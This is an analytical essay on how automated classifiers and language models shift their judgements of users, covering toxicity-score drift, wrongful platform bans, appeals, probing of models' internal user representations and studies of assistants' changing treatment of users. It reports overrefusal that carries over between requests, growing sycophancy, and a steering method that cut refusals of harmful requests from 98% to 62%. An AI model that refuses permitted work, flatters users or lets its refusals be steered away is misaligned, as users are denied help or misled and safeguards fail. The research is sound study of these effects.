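Perspective gives a text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw launched it in 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, some of them from the comment systems of publishers such as the New York Times. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored about 100,000 web passages in February 2023 that Perspective had first scored before September 2020. The dataset splits each passage into an opening, called a prompt, and a continuation.

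| | Original scores | Scores in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts rated toxic (above 0.5) | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of a prompt | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Whole passages scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

By these counts, the number of toxic prompts fell by 46%, although the paper gives 49%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

Those 232 prompts show that Perspective's scores did not shift uniformly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which analyzes language models used as graders, distinguishes updates that move all scores together from updates that change their order. An operator can undo the first kind by moving the threshold. Some texts crossed Perspective's 0.5 threshold in each direction, which could not have happened if their order had stayed the same, so no new threshold could restore all the old labels.

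Jigsaw ran a group for announcing changes but said it couldn't notify users of every update. Pozzobon and colleagues found that the measured toxicity of one published technique had dropped from 33.2% to 23.6% within months, and no announcement explained the drop. Users also couldn't keep using an older version.

This is a clear case of a deployed classifier changing its labels for identical inputs, in this case by becoming more lenient. Some of the change may have been an improvement, since an early version rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. But if a website kept the same threshold, its rules would have loosened without its operators deciding to relax them. Two sets of scores can't show whether the change came gradually over many updates or in one or two large steps.

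*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that OpenAI's moderation classifier stayed constant between publicly announced updates. It also found that the refusal rates of OpenAI's and DeepSeek's language models changed over time, partly in ways OpenAI hadn't documented. For example, GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel-related content rose sharply, while GPT-5's did not.

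Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another service. Nobody will be able to rescore old texts with it after that, so Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets.

Every site that still uses Perspective will have to replace it, which can also change how posts are labeled. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that recent language models mostly agree on how to label posts, but Gemini 3.5 rated as safe some posts that Gemma 4 had labeled as intolerance or threats. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found that possible replacements had low agreement with human judgements on slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Arbitrary choices made while building a model can also change its decisions, and *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in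 Content Moderation* (2024) found that the effect differs between the demographic groups a text is about.

### The wrongful bans of 2026

None of the year's best-known incidents shows gradual drift. Discord's incident was a software fault, and Google's was an isolated false alarm. Meta's incidents were a series of mistakes, only partly explained, during a deliberate change of system.

In March, Meta announced that it would give AI more power to judge accounts and handle appeals. That month it flagged the accounts of Camille Hanson, who teaches English online to nearly a million followers, for fraud and deception. Meta rejected her appeal after a week and told her she couldn't request another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) also describes an influencer whose account Meta restored, banned again days later over copyright, and restored again. Athenia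 Rodney, who runs a community group, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. The system may have misjudged her even though it judged the posts correctly.

More than 60,000 people signed a petition for human review of appeals. The group behind it also offers account recovery services, as 凤凰网科技 notes in *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), so it has an interest in the issue.

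Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It added that older AI tools had banned all five accounts that the New York Times asked about. If "mistakes" includes missed violations, both percentages could be true while wrongful bans increase. For example, if human reviewers catch 800 of 1,000 violations and wrongly punish 100 users, they make 300 mistakes. A tool that catches 10% more violations would catch 880 and miss 120. If it made 13% fewer mistakes overall, it would make 261 and wrongly punish 141 users.

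Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June. If honest users now lose their accounts more often, that would be classification drift caused by a management decision. Showing this would require comparable error rates from before and after the change.

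On October 17, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. A spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and had wrongly taken the account down. This false alarm resembles the banks' trouble with AI agents, and such alarms could become more common as more honest people use these tools, though one suspension isn't enough to tell whether that is happening.

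Meta also blamed technical errors when the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained of restrictions before the October election. Brazil's electoral prosecutors disputed this because the errors varied by candidate. The dispute concerns unequal treatment at one time, so it provides little evidence about drift.

Discord's software compares uploaded images with known harmful material. A close match should pause the user's uploads until an employee has checked the image. From May 2026, a bug banned users instead and kept the bans in place after employees cleared the accounts. Discord said in a statement that this affected about 8,200 accounts up to early July, plus about 200 more in a single weekend. The company has reinstated them all.

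In *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, Dellinger (2026) attributes all the bans to grid-like pictures such as chessboards. But GMX quotes Discord's technology chief as linking only the last 200 or so bans to grids and the rest to other harmless images.

The earlier bans averaged at least 125 a day, so the weekend that drew attention to the problem was no worse than usual. A fault that starts suddenly can still go unnoticed for two months if it affects a small, steady number of people. There is no evidence that Discord trained a model on its list of banned accounts, but such a model would have learned from thousands of users whom Discord's staff had cleared.

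On November 28, a developer named Noah posted that Google had disabled his account while he was trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, its coding tool. Other developers feared that they could lose their email by using Google's AI. Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part", blamed automated systems that look for hijacked accounts, and said the suspension was unrelated to AI use. The company said that people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity normally get a warning and then lose access only to that service.

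Google restored Noah's account within a day and promised to let more users recover accounts by text message. Millions of people had seen his post, and a Google DeepMind employee had replied to the discussion, so his quick recovery may not be typical. Google said such errors are rare but gave no rate, so it is unclear whether they have become more common.

### Appeals as a source of corrected labels

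A successful appeal gives the operator evidence that its decision was wrong, which a bank rarely gets after refusing an applicant. The operator can correct the label and train the next model on it. But this corrects labels only for people who choose to appeal.

Suppose a platform bans 10,000 accounts, 500 of the owners appeal, and 300 of them win. Even if every appeal decision is right, the share of wrongful bans could be anywhere from 3% to 98%, because nobody has checked the other 9,500. The 60% success rate applies only to the people who appealed. If the platform made appealing harder, it would record fewer mistakes even if it wrongly banned just as many people.

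Differences in appeal rates can lead a system to treat groups unequally, even if it initially made the same number of errors against each. For example, two groups might each have 1,000 wrongly banned members, with 20% appealing in the first group and 5% in the second, perhaps because more of the second group are newcomers who leave instead. If every appeal succeeds, 800 people from the first group and 950 from the second remain in the data as rule-breakers. A model trained on those records could become harsher toward the second group.

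Appeals are even weaker evidence of how many bans are wrong if the model that decides them resembles the one that issued the bans. Suppose 1,000 wrongly banned people appeal. A human reviewer who spots 90% of the mistakes restores 900 accounts, while a model that repeats the original mistake 80% of the time restores only 200. With the model, the platform would report far fewer overturned bans, which could look like better moderation, but two checks would have confirmed a false label for 800 people. How far this applies to Meta depends on how often its appeal system disagrees with the system that issued the ban, which can't be determined from its 13% figure.

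Some communities let other members review moderation decisions even if the affected person doesn't complain. On Wikipedia, any uninvolved editor can undo a bad revert, and the discussion site Slashdot let its users evaluate moderators' decisions. A platform that bans people over private material can't open its cases to the public, but it could ask reviewers to recheck a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed, without telling them the original decision.

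## Experiments on how language models picture their users

If a language model treats someone as a teenager or an expert, that judgement exists only in the numbers it computes while reading the conversation. Researchers have to extract it, whereas an auditor could in principle look up a bank's stored fraud scores or a platform's record of strikes. Experiments show that models estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, that these estimates affect the answers, and that one or two messages can overturn them. Most of these changes are responses to something the user wrote, so they aren't drift. The first direct evidence that a model also represents a user as benign or hostile appeared in September 2026.

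### How a probe is trained and tested

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In a typical model with eight billion parameters, each list has 4,096 entries. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the user from one of these lists.

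To train a probe for age, researchers collect conversations in which they know the user's age group. They run each conversation through the model, often add an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is", and save the activations at the last token. For a property with two values, the probe then computes

p = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training finds the w and b that best predict the known labels and doesn't change the language model. A property with four values, such as age group, needs a set of weights for each value.

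The researchers test the probe on conversations they held back. Because a probe has thousands of weights, it can also fit patterns that arose by chance, so researchers often shuffle the labels and train it again as a check. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) applies this check to models reading artificial sequences, for which the correct estimate is known at every step. The probes explained 83% to 99% of the variation in the correct estimates, and almost none with shuffled labels. But a probe trained on one kind of sequence worked poorly on a very different kind.

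An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, the researchers steer the model by adding N times the probe's weight vector w to the activations h, then let the model continue. If pushing the activations toward "older adult" makes the same question produce advice suited to an older adult, the representation affects behavior. Any large disturbance can change an answer, so they also try a random vector of the same size for comparison.

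*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) tested whether two models' recommendations depend on their beliefs about the user's preferences. Injecting a different belief into one model partly shifted its recommendations to match, while injecting a random vector barely changed them. The other model's recommendations matched the injected belief only 52% of the time, close to chance, so it apparently made little use of its belief about the user, even though a probe could read that belief.

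### Age, gender, education and status

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) started this line of work in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model from Meta. Real conversations rarely come with these labels, so they trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-3.5. They also built a dashboard that lets users see and change the model's current estimates. Nineteen people tried it. After six turns, the estimates were right 78% of the time, but less accurate for women.

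The team's 2025 follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?*, extended the work to several open models. Probes trained on artificial conversations predicted the gender of real Reddit users from their comments with 89.5% accuracy. The team then steered the models' answers to 120 requests, which had the same effects as stating the user's traits in the prompt. As they gradually raised the user's socioeconomic status in the models' internal representation, the models suggested increasingly expensive items. The researchers had to drop the non-binary category, partly because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

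### When stereotypes outweigh what users state

When a language model writes a simulated user's lines, it often conveys the user's gender through stereotypes, and a probe trained on those conversations may learn the stereotypes instead. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) separates stereotypes from stated identity by using 14,000 conversations built from templates. The simulated user began by either stating an age, gender, race or socioeconomic status or revealing nothing. The user then made six rounds of requests for advice, either on neutral topics or on foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits stereotypically linked to some group. The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions, where accuracy reached 100%.

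Among users who had revealed nothing about their background, a probe of Gemma 2 9B classified 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian interests as Asian, compared with 7.4% of those with neutral interests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. The models rarely disclosed these assumptions, naming the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers even when users asked directly. But when a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

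Stating an identity reduced the effect of stereotypes but did not eliminate it. For white users, non-binary users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, Gemma's probe classified the user as the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and as the stated group in 24% to 39%. Llama's probe misclassified users' gender up to 38.6% of the time. Stereotypes also affected Gemma's answers, where mentions of the stereotyped gender became 8 to 26 percentage points more common.

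Steering the models toward a user's stated identity largely corrected this. For users who had not stated an identity, Neplenbroek and colleagues tried steering toward "no information", but the models then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. So a method that can make a model use a known identity may not stop it from guessing an unknown one.

### Reading the user model with a second model

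Researchers who train a separate probe for each trait can only ask questions they thought of in advance. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the AI research lab Transluce instead trained a copy of the language model to take in the original's activations and answer ordinary questions about the user. They call this copy a decoder.

They trained it on what they call revealed beliefs, the estimates about a user that a model acts on, which may be wrong. For example, to find out which country a model places the user in, they might ask the model where to renew a driver's license and see which country the answer applies to.

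On real conversations with people who had reported their gender, the decoder for Llama 3.1 8B was right 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on people's true gender did. This suggests a probe trained on the truth can miss some of the mistakes a model makes about its users.

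Choi and colleagues also tested steering, in which they adjusted a model's activations until a decoder reported a different user. When the decoder read only a middle layer, the model often kept answering as before, even though that decoder was good at reading the model's picture of its user. A decoder that read every layer gave much better control. Anyone correcting a model's picture of its user through a display of these readings would need to check the answers too, because the displayed trait can change without changing how the model treats the user.

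### When the user changes midway

Families share computers, so the person typing can change during a conversation. In 2025, a researcher tested how quickly such a change showed up in Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. The age probes were trained using the 600 conversations about age in Chen and colleagues' data, and the best reached about 95% accuracy on conversations held back from training.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 48 test conversations, each with five messages from the user. The first two messages came from one age group and the last three from another. There were four conversations for each of the 12 possible changes. In some conversations the users announced the change, as when a child said he had to go to bed and his mother was taking over. In others the messages changed without notice, for example from a story about a teddy bear to a memo about project deadlines.

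When the change of user was announced, the probe switched to the new age group almost immediately. Without an announcement, the switch took zero to two turns on average, depending on the new user's age. In one unannounced change from child to adult, the probe still read "adolescent" at the adult's second message, while in another it had reached "adult" by then.

The probe identified adolescents immediately in every conversation, but this may reflect the probe more than the model. The researcher stopped counting as soon as the probe was right, so a probe that tended to output "adolescent" when uncertain would seem to recognize adolescents immediately. The probe also classified the adult as an adolescent at first, which fits this explanation. The count doesn't show whether the classification stayed correct afterward.

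The model's answers were much less accurate than the probe's. When the researcher asked which age group the user belonged to, the model mostly answered "child", whoever the user was. Steering the activations toward the correct group improved its answers. An assistant may therefore be unable to report an estimate that is readable in its activations, and asking it is a poor way to track changes in that estimate.

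### How far one phrase can move the estimate

A 2026 study of the same small model looked at much smaller changes. The researcher wrote 48 neutral messages about subjects such as travel, cooking and tech support, and changed one feature at a time to produce 520 pairs. Probes for age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood measured the difference between the two messages in each pair.

Some of the effects were surprisingly large:

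| Change to the message | Effect on the probe |
|---|---|
| One emoji added | Gender changed in 15% of relevant messages, always from male to female |
| "Five-star" or a similar luxury term added | Socioeconomic status changed in 6 of 10 pairs |
| "Cheapest" or a similar budget term added | Socioeconomic status changed in 1 of 16 pairs |
| More complex grammar | Education rose in about 17% of pairs |
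| Typos added | Education usually fell when it changed, in 8% of pairs |
| British spelling or expanded contractions | Almost no effect on any trait |

The researcher then trained new probes on three larger models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The pattern of effects was very similar, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92, although the emoji's effect on gender was less than half as strong in two of them. These models come from three developers, so the associations are probably not specific to one company's training.

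The study has only one example of phrasing changing the answer by changing the model's picture of the user. A user asked for practical advice on staying calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. Adding an emoji moved the gender reading from 88% male to 90% female, and the answer gave more reassurance about anxiety. When the researcher kept the emoji but steered the gender reading back to male, the extra reassurance disappeared. This is the right kind of test, but it would have to be run on many more requests to show how often the effect occurs.

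Readers of the study doubted some of the results. The probe rated "My husband and I" as 97% male, compared with 94% for a neutral message and 95% for "My wife and I". One reader suggested that any explicitly male word might push the probe toward "male", whoever the word refers to. The researcher agreed this was possible and didn't expect the exact order to replicate, since each figure came from a single phrase. Similarly, the mood probe only partly separated the user's own mood from the emotional tone of the conversation.

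### Leakage and transfer

A critic of the age experiment objected more broadly that information could leak into the probe from the topic and the added sentence. If the probe classifies a user who asks about dinosaurs as a child, it may have learned to detect the topic rather than the user's age. When the person changed without an announcement, the topic changed too, so the results don't show how much of the quick updating was about the person.

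The added sentence, "I think the age of this user is", creates a subtler problem because it prompts the model to guess an age, which the probe then reads. This shows that the model can estimate the user's age when prompted, but it may not do so when it is just answering a question about cooking. Steering helps to answer this objection if it still changes the model's response to the user's request when the researchers leave out the added sentence.

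Transfer is the other weakness. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained one set of probes on requests that opened with an explicit or stereotypical cue about the user. They trained another set on natural conversations, using the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user as labels. They then tried both sets on both kinds of text. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives every category equal weight and has a maximum of 1:

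| Model | Cue-trained probes, on cues | Cue-trained probes, on conversations | Conversation-trained probes, on cues | Conversation-trained probes, on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The comparison slightly favors the second set, because the labels for natural conversations came from the same multiple-choice questions it was trained on. Even so, a near-perfect score on artificial cues is weak evidence of good performance on ordinary conversation. The 89.5% accuracy on Reddit comments shows that some probes transfer well, at least for gender. Nobody has shown this for the probes that measured how fast a model updates, so the reported speeds are best treated as rough estimates.

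### Is this updating or drift?

If a mother takes over a conversation from her son, the model should change its estimate of the user's age. Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much. The new odds that the user is one kind of person rather than another equal the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the first kind is to write the message than the second.

In the study of single phrases, the probe put the probability that a neutral message came from a man at 94%, or odds of about 16 to 1. "As a dad of three" raised this to 99.6%, while "As a mum of three" lowered it only to 50%. The percentages look lopsided because the starting point was so heavily male, but the probe treated the phrases as equally strong evidence, since each changed the odds by a factor of about 16 in opposite directions. That factor is far too small for a phrase that reveals the writer's gender almost conclusively.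 Reaching 95% female from the same starting point would require a factor of about 300.

The reverse mistake occurs when a man states his gender and then asks about clothing design, and the probe's reading switches to female because the model gives the weaker evidence more weight. Both mistakes are biases in how the model updates, and they were present from the start. They are not drift, because the same messages would get the same reading tomorrow.

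Within a conversation, drift would mean that the model's estimate of the user changes although the user has revealed nothing new and relevant. The best place to look for this is in Neplenbroek and colleagues' neutral conversations, which show two signs of it. After six rounds about topics such as bread and water, OLMo 2's probe recovered the age that users had stated at the start in only 67% of cases. When users had stated no age, the probes for Llama and Gemma came to classify them as children.

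Both signs could be faults in the probes, which had been trained only on introductions and might work less well later in a conversation. For the stated ages, the researchers also checked which age group the model assigned the highest probability as the ending to the sentence about the user's age. At the end, this was still the right group about 90% of the time for all three models. Much of OLMo's apparent forgetting was therefore probably due to errors in the probe.

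Real drift could still occur within a conversation. The model's weights don't change, but it bases its estimate of the user on the text so far, including its own replies. If it mistakes an adult for a child and starts to answer in simple language, those replies become part of the evidence for its next estimate, which would create a small feedback loop like the ones in fraud detection. Researchers could test for this by keeping the user's messages fixed, replacing the model's replies with ones written for an adult or a child, and checking whether the estimate changes.

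Researchers studying drift would have to choose their measure carefully, since different measures can give different results for the same model. Holmov and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's default user was male, though with limited confidence. But when Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 models for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. Researchers who changed their questions halfway through a study could mistake such a difference for drift.

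### The search for a representation of hostile users

Whether a model represents the user as an attacker matters more for refusals and accusations than age or gender. Hryszko (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, argues that training pulls models in two directions by rewarding them both for satisfying users and for refusing attacks disguised as innocent requests. Hryszko therefore predicted that probes should separate hostile from benign users, and that the probes' readings should be related to whether the model complies or resists. In March 2026, Hryszko wrote that no published work had looked for such a representation.

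*Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) showed that steering a model's representation of the user's persona could get it to release harmful information. This shows that the perceived user affects the model's answers, but not that the model sorts users into hostile and benign on its own. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude's suspicion of borderline requests varied with which real person the user appeared to be, but it measured Claude's replies, not its activations.

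Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026), in *Do You Trust Me?*, probed three models for how trustworthy human readers had found 1,400 personal accounts of buying and using products. An account can seem more or less trustworthy than its writer is, so the probes don't measure what a user intends to do with the model. The signal was also weak. The researchers trained a probe on each of hundreds of small components in every model, and the best ones were 62% to 67% accurate. If half of the 280 or so test accounts counted as trustworthy, the best of 1,000 useless probes could reach about 60% by luck.

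Probes for harmful requests classify the text rather than the person who sent it. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo et al., 2026), for example, studies how adversarial inputs change the geometry of a model's activations. A security analyst who pastes in an attack and asks for an explanation has sent an adversarial input without being an adversary. A stalker who politely asks for someone's work schedule intends harm, but the request looks ordinary. To distinguish how a model represents the user from how it represents the request, researchers would need cases in which the same request comes from different people.

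Hryszko also rules out the "Assistant Axis", a direction that Lu and colleagues found in three open models. It measures how far a model has moved from its usual assistant persona. The models drifted along it during emotional and philosophical conversations but not during coding. This drift concerns the model's own character, not its picture of the user.

The study by Holmov and colleagues is the closest match to Hryszko's prediction so far. They compressed a model's activations into 128 numbers and wrote these into a second copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation. They trained the compression until the second copy gave the same answers as the first to multiple-choice questions about the user, so the 128 numbers had to contain the model's estimate of the user. One of the questions was whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial.

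For Llama 3.1 8B, steering with these numbers changed 78% of the model's answers about a trait, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random vector. It also changed 37% of the answers about other traits, so it was not very precise. The model's estimate of where a user fell between "adversarial" and "benign" predicted refusals with 88% accuracy on 390 prompts. Moving this estimate toward "benign" reduced refusals of the same harmful requests from 98% to 62%. Changing the user's represented gender had little more effect than a random vector.

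The experiment is good evidence that at least one small model has something like a representation of hostile users, and that this representation affects its behavior. It is less clear that the representation is about the user rather than the request. Most of the hostile examples probably came from a collection of about 31,000 adversarial prompts, where hostile users and suspicious requests nearly always occur together. The direction identified with hostility could therefore partly encode how harmful the request seems. Steering doesn't rule this out, because it could work by making the model represent the same request as less harmful.

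The direction also reflected traits that have little to do with an attack. Changing a user from adversarial to benign moved the activations in nearly the same direction as changing the user from skeptical of AI to trusting, from intolerant of its errors to tolerant, or from hostile in manner to conversational (average similarity 0.91, where 1 means identical). An honest customer who distrusts chatbots and snaps at their mistakes could therefore end up closer to the adversarial end than a polite fraudster.

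All three models treated the default user as benign with 98% confidence. Holmov and colleagues leave open how this estimate changes over long interactions. Researchers could measure it after every message while an honest user does hours of ordinary security work, to see whether it moves toward "adversarial" even though the user's purpose stays the same.

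## Evidence that assistants change their treatment of a user

People notice only how a model treats them, not its internal picture of them. Researchers have found that this treatment can shift as a conversation or a stored memory grows. Some models become more distant or refuse more, while others become more agreeable. In most of these studies the user also said new things, so the model may have been responding to new information. The clearest evidence of drift comes from tests in which the earlier text revealed nothing relevant about the user.

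### Users who disclose suicide risk

In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues asked 43 American therapists and trainees to play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each conversation had seven turns, and each turn disclosed another risk factor for suicide, such as a past attempt or a diagnosis of depression. The order of disclosures differed between the five clients. The participants rated 829 replies on five good clinical practices, including whether the model named the risk and invited the person to say more.

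Only 14% of replies contained such an invitation, and invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. For a message about past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% on the first turn to 0.8% on the seventh. The researchers worry that someone who has just confided in a chatbot could experience this as rejection.

But nearly all the model's replies still expressed empathy, and it became more likely to acknowledge the risk, with the odds rising by 62% about every two turns. At that rate, the chance that it would acknowledge a message about past suicidal thoughts would rise from 27% on the first turn to about 60% on the seventh. So the model seems to have detected the growing danger while doing less to keep the person talking about it.

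The number of risk factors rose with the number of turns, so the study can't show whether the length of the conversation or the seriousness of the disclosures caused the change. A test in which a client disclosed one risk factor and then sent six neutral messages would help to separate the two. The study also tested only one model.

A larger test suggests that chatbots don't generally withdraw from suicidal users. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down outside help up to ten times, and then asked to talk about medieval history. Every chatbot recommended outside help at first. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped at the first refusal, continuing through an average of 0.01 refusals, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued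 through an average of 9.94. The chatbots that stopped sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support, so in that sense they moved closer to the user.

The change of subject tested whether an alarming disclosure affects later, harmless conversation. After the user had moved on to medieval history, the chatbot recommended help again in 54% of conversations. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 1.3% of its conversations and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 99.3%. The odds of a repeat recommendation were ten times as high if the user had expressed an intention to act as when they had expressed only a passive wish to be dead. Someone who was suicidal a few minutes ago may still be at risk, so this isn't drift. But it does show that one disclosure can affect how a model handles an unrelated topic, and that the effect varies greatly between models.

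Nepal and colleagues also compared two consecutive versions of each of five chatbots. All five newer versions stopped recommending help sooner, and those in OpenAI's two product lines persisted through about half as many refusals on average. A user who said the same things before and after an update could therefore get different treatment. These changes came from new models rather than longer conversations.

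### Abusive users and a long argument

*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on harmless tasks such as coding and writing while a simulated user grew more abusive over five turns. The models broke off none of the 384 conversations in the first three turns, four on the fourth turn and 62 on the fifth. The rate on the fifth turn ranged from 0% for four of the models to 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

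A model can also withdraw without ending the conversation, which a count of endings would miss. Claude Fable 5 never ended a conversation and always said it was still available, but on the fifth turn it did some work on the task in only 7 of 48 conversations, compared with 44 of 48 for Grok 4.5.

The insults got worse with every turn, so the models may have been reacting to the latest message rather than to a growing record of abuse. Four conversations that a model ended on the fourth turn offer slight evidence for this. The researchers sent a fifth, more abusive message anyway, and in three of the four the model did not break off again. In a smaller comparison where the user stayed frustrated but never insulted the model, models ended 1 of 64 conversations, compared with 11 of 96 abusive ones on the same tasks, so repeated complaints alone seem to have had little effect.

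*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) examines a single 86-turn conversation in Korean with an unnamed commercial model. Lee sorted the model's replies into normal work, refusals, and comments about its own role. Most were normal work until about turn 30, after which refusals and comments about its role became more common. The model readily analyzed other companies but said it lacked the information to judge its own provider.

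This is weak evidence that refusals build up as a conversation gets longer, because the topic changed too. The early questions included the prospects of hiring startups in Korea, while many of the later ones were about the provider and its policies. Lee was also the user, deliberately pressed the model on its contradictions, and selected material in which an early refusal had become a pattern. The paper's curve shows pressure toward refusal rising smoothly over the session, but the fitting method assumed gradual change. Asking the same questions about the provider at the start of a new conversation would have been a better test.

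The model also accepted many of Lee's criticisms. It called Lee's theory that the model was promoting its provider's paid services "logically very natural", but would not judge whether the theory was true. A model can therefore become more agreeable on one point while still refusing on another in the same conversation.

### Whether one refusal leads to another

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested more directly how an earlier request affects a later one. The main experiment used 60 questions that asked for a negative opinion, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. Jordan put each question to nine models on its own, after a request on another topic that was designed to be refused, and after a simple factual question that the model could answer. The table shows how often the models gave the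 opinion:

| Model | Question on its own | After an unrelated refusal | After an answered question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 44.0% | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.7% | 16.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.0% | 13.5% | 4.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 35.3% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.8% | 33.0% | 11.5% |
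| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.2% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The last column comes from a separate comparison, in which the rates for the question alone were within about two percentage points of those shown here.

An unrelated refusal made five models less willing to answer and two more willing, with no clear change for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. But an answered question lowered the answer rate for all nine models, and it lowered GPT-5 mini's rate much more than a refusal did. The drop after a refusal is therefore poor evidence that the model had become suspicious of the user.

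Asking what services advertising agencies offer reveals nothing bad about anyone, yet this question, which the models answered, made them less willing to answer the next one. This fits the definition of classification drift fairly well if the category is "someone who gets an answer". It happened after a single exchange, though, so it doesn't show a gradual change.

Jordan also used requests that a given model sometimes refused, taken from public tests of refusal and labeled by people as harmless or controversial. Here an earlier answered question made little difference. An earlier refused request of a similar kind lowered compliance by roughly 5 to 28 percentage points for all five models with at least 20 test requests. Each model got each request only once per condition, so the individual figures are rough.

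These results look more like suspicion carrying over from one request to the next, but the model may just be staying consistent with its last reply, which is how Jordan interprets the overall pattern. Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the user's first request and replacing the model's refusal with a neutral reply. If the model still refused the next request more often, the cause would be the user's first request rather than the model's refusal, and if it didn't, the cause would be the refusal.

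A mistaken refusal could also provoke behavior that seems to justify it. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how users either escalate or stop when a chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word. If an honest user escalates to insults, the model then has a real reason to set limits, and some of the models that Guey and colleagues tested would end the conversation. Nobody appears to have tested this whole loop. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) provides a way to study the opposite process, in which a model becomes helpful again once it is clear that a refused user's purpose is harmless.

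Even a single refusal can affect someone looking for emotional support. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who use language models for emotional support and 21 mental health professionals. Participants rated the effects of example refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average rating was 3.49 for short-term effects, or slightly harmful, and 4.07 for long-term effects, or roughly neutral.

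### Stored profiles and growing agreement

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), researchers at MIT and Penn State University, studied the opposite tendency, sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters its user too much. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, they had 38 American college students use GPT 4.1 Mini for their everyday questions for two weeks. Each student had one continuous conversation with the model, and the students sent an average of 90 messages each.

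The researchers then asked five models for personal advice under four conditions: with no earlier text, with an artificial conversation unrelated to the student, with the student's real conversation, and with a short profile of the student like those assistants store in memory. A language model judged whether each answer suggested that the person asking for advice had done anything wrong. If it did not, the researchers counted it as agreement.

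The profiles raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, compared with no earlier text. They made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout, but the students' real conversations raised that model's agreement by 25%. Neither the profiles nor the real conversations significantly changed GPT 5.1's answers, so an assistant can apparently use information about a person without becoming more agreeable.

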